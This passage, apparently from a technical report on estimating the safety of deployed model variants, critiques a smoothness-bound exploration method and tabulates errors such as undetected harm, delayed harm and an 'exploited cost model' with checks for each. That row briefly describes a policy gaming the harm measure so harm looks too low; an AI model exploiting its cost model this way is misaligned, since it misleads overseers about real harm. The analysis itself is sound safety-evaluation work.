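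The method replaces a limit on harm with a limit, L, on how quickly harm grows, so a wrong L is again a systematic error. If the true L is ten times the assumed one, a mistake inside the trusted region can do ten times as much harm. The method also assumes that abstaining is harmless, which isn't true of withholding an urgent treatment. Abstaining also gives no information about what committing would have done.

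Liaw and Plaut also point out that no loss in their model is irreparable. A loss of a million units is catastrophic in a run of a million rounds but has little effect on the average over a trillion. A patient's death, by contrast, is just as serious however many more people the hospital treats.

### How to look for each error

| Error | Effect on the safety estimate | Check that can reveal it | What the check misses |
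|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Harm looks too high or too low | Repeat the trial with new data | Errors that affect every trial equally |
| Detector misses harm | Harm looks too low | Have people label a random sample of unflagged answers | Harm that the reviewers also fail to recognise |
| Smoothness bound too small | Unsafe settings look safe | Compare each new result with the interval predicted for it | Narrow dips between measured settings |
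| Smoothness bound too large | Safe settings look unsafe | Watch for a safe set that stops growing | Whether a smaller bound would be valid |
| Interference between users | Harm looks too high or too low | Test whether the model's errors are related to other users' treatment | Connections that the test leaves out |
| Changing conditions | Harm looks too high or too low | Compare recent results with older ones | Changes after the variant loses its traffic |
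| Delayed harm | A harmful variant usually looks too safe | Keep users on one version and follow them for longer | Harm that appears after the follow-up ends |
| Exploited cost model | Harm looks too low | Have people label answers from the new policy | Rare failures that are absent from the sample |
| Harm without a known maximum | Average harm looks too low until a disaster happens | Test extreme situations in simulation | Disasters that the simulation cannot produce |
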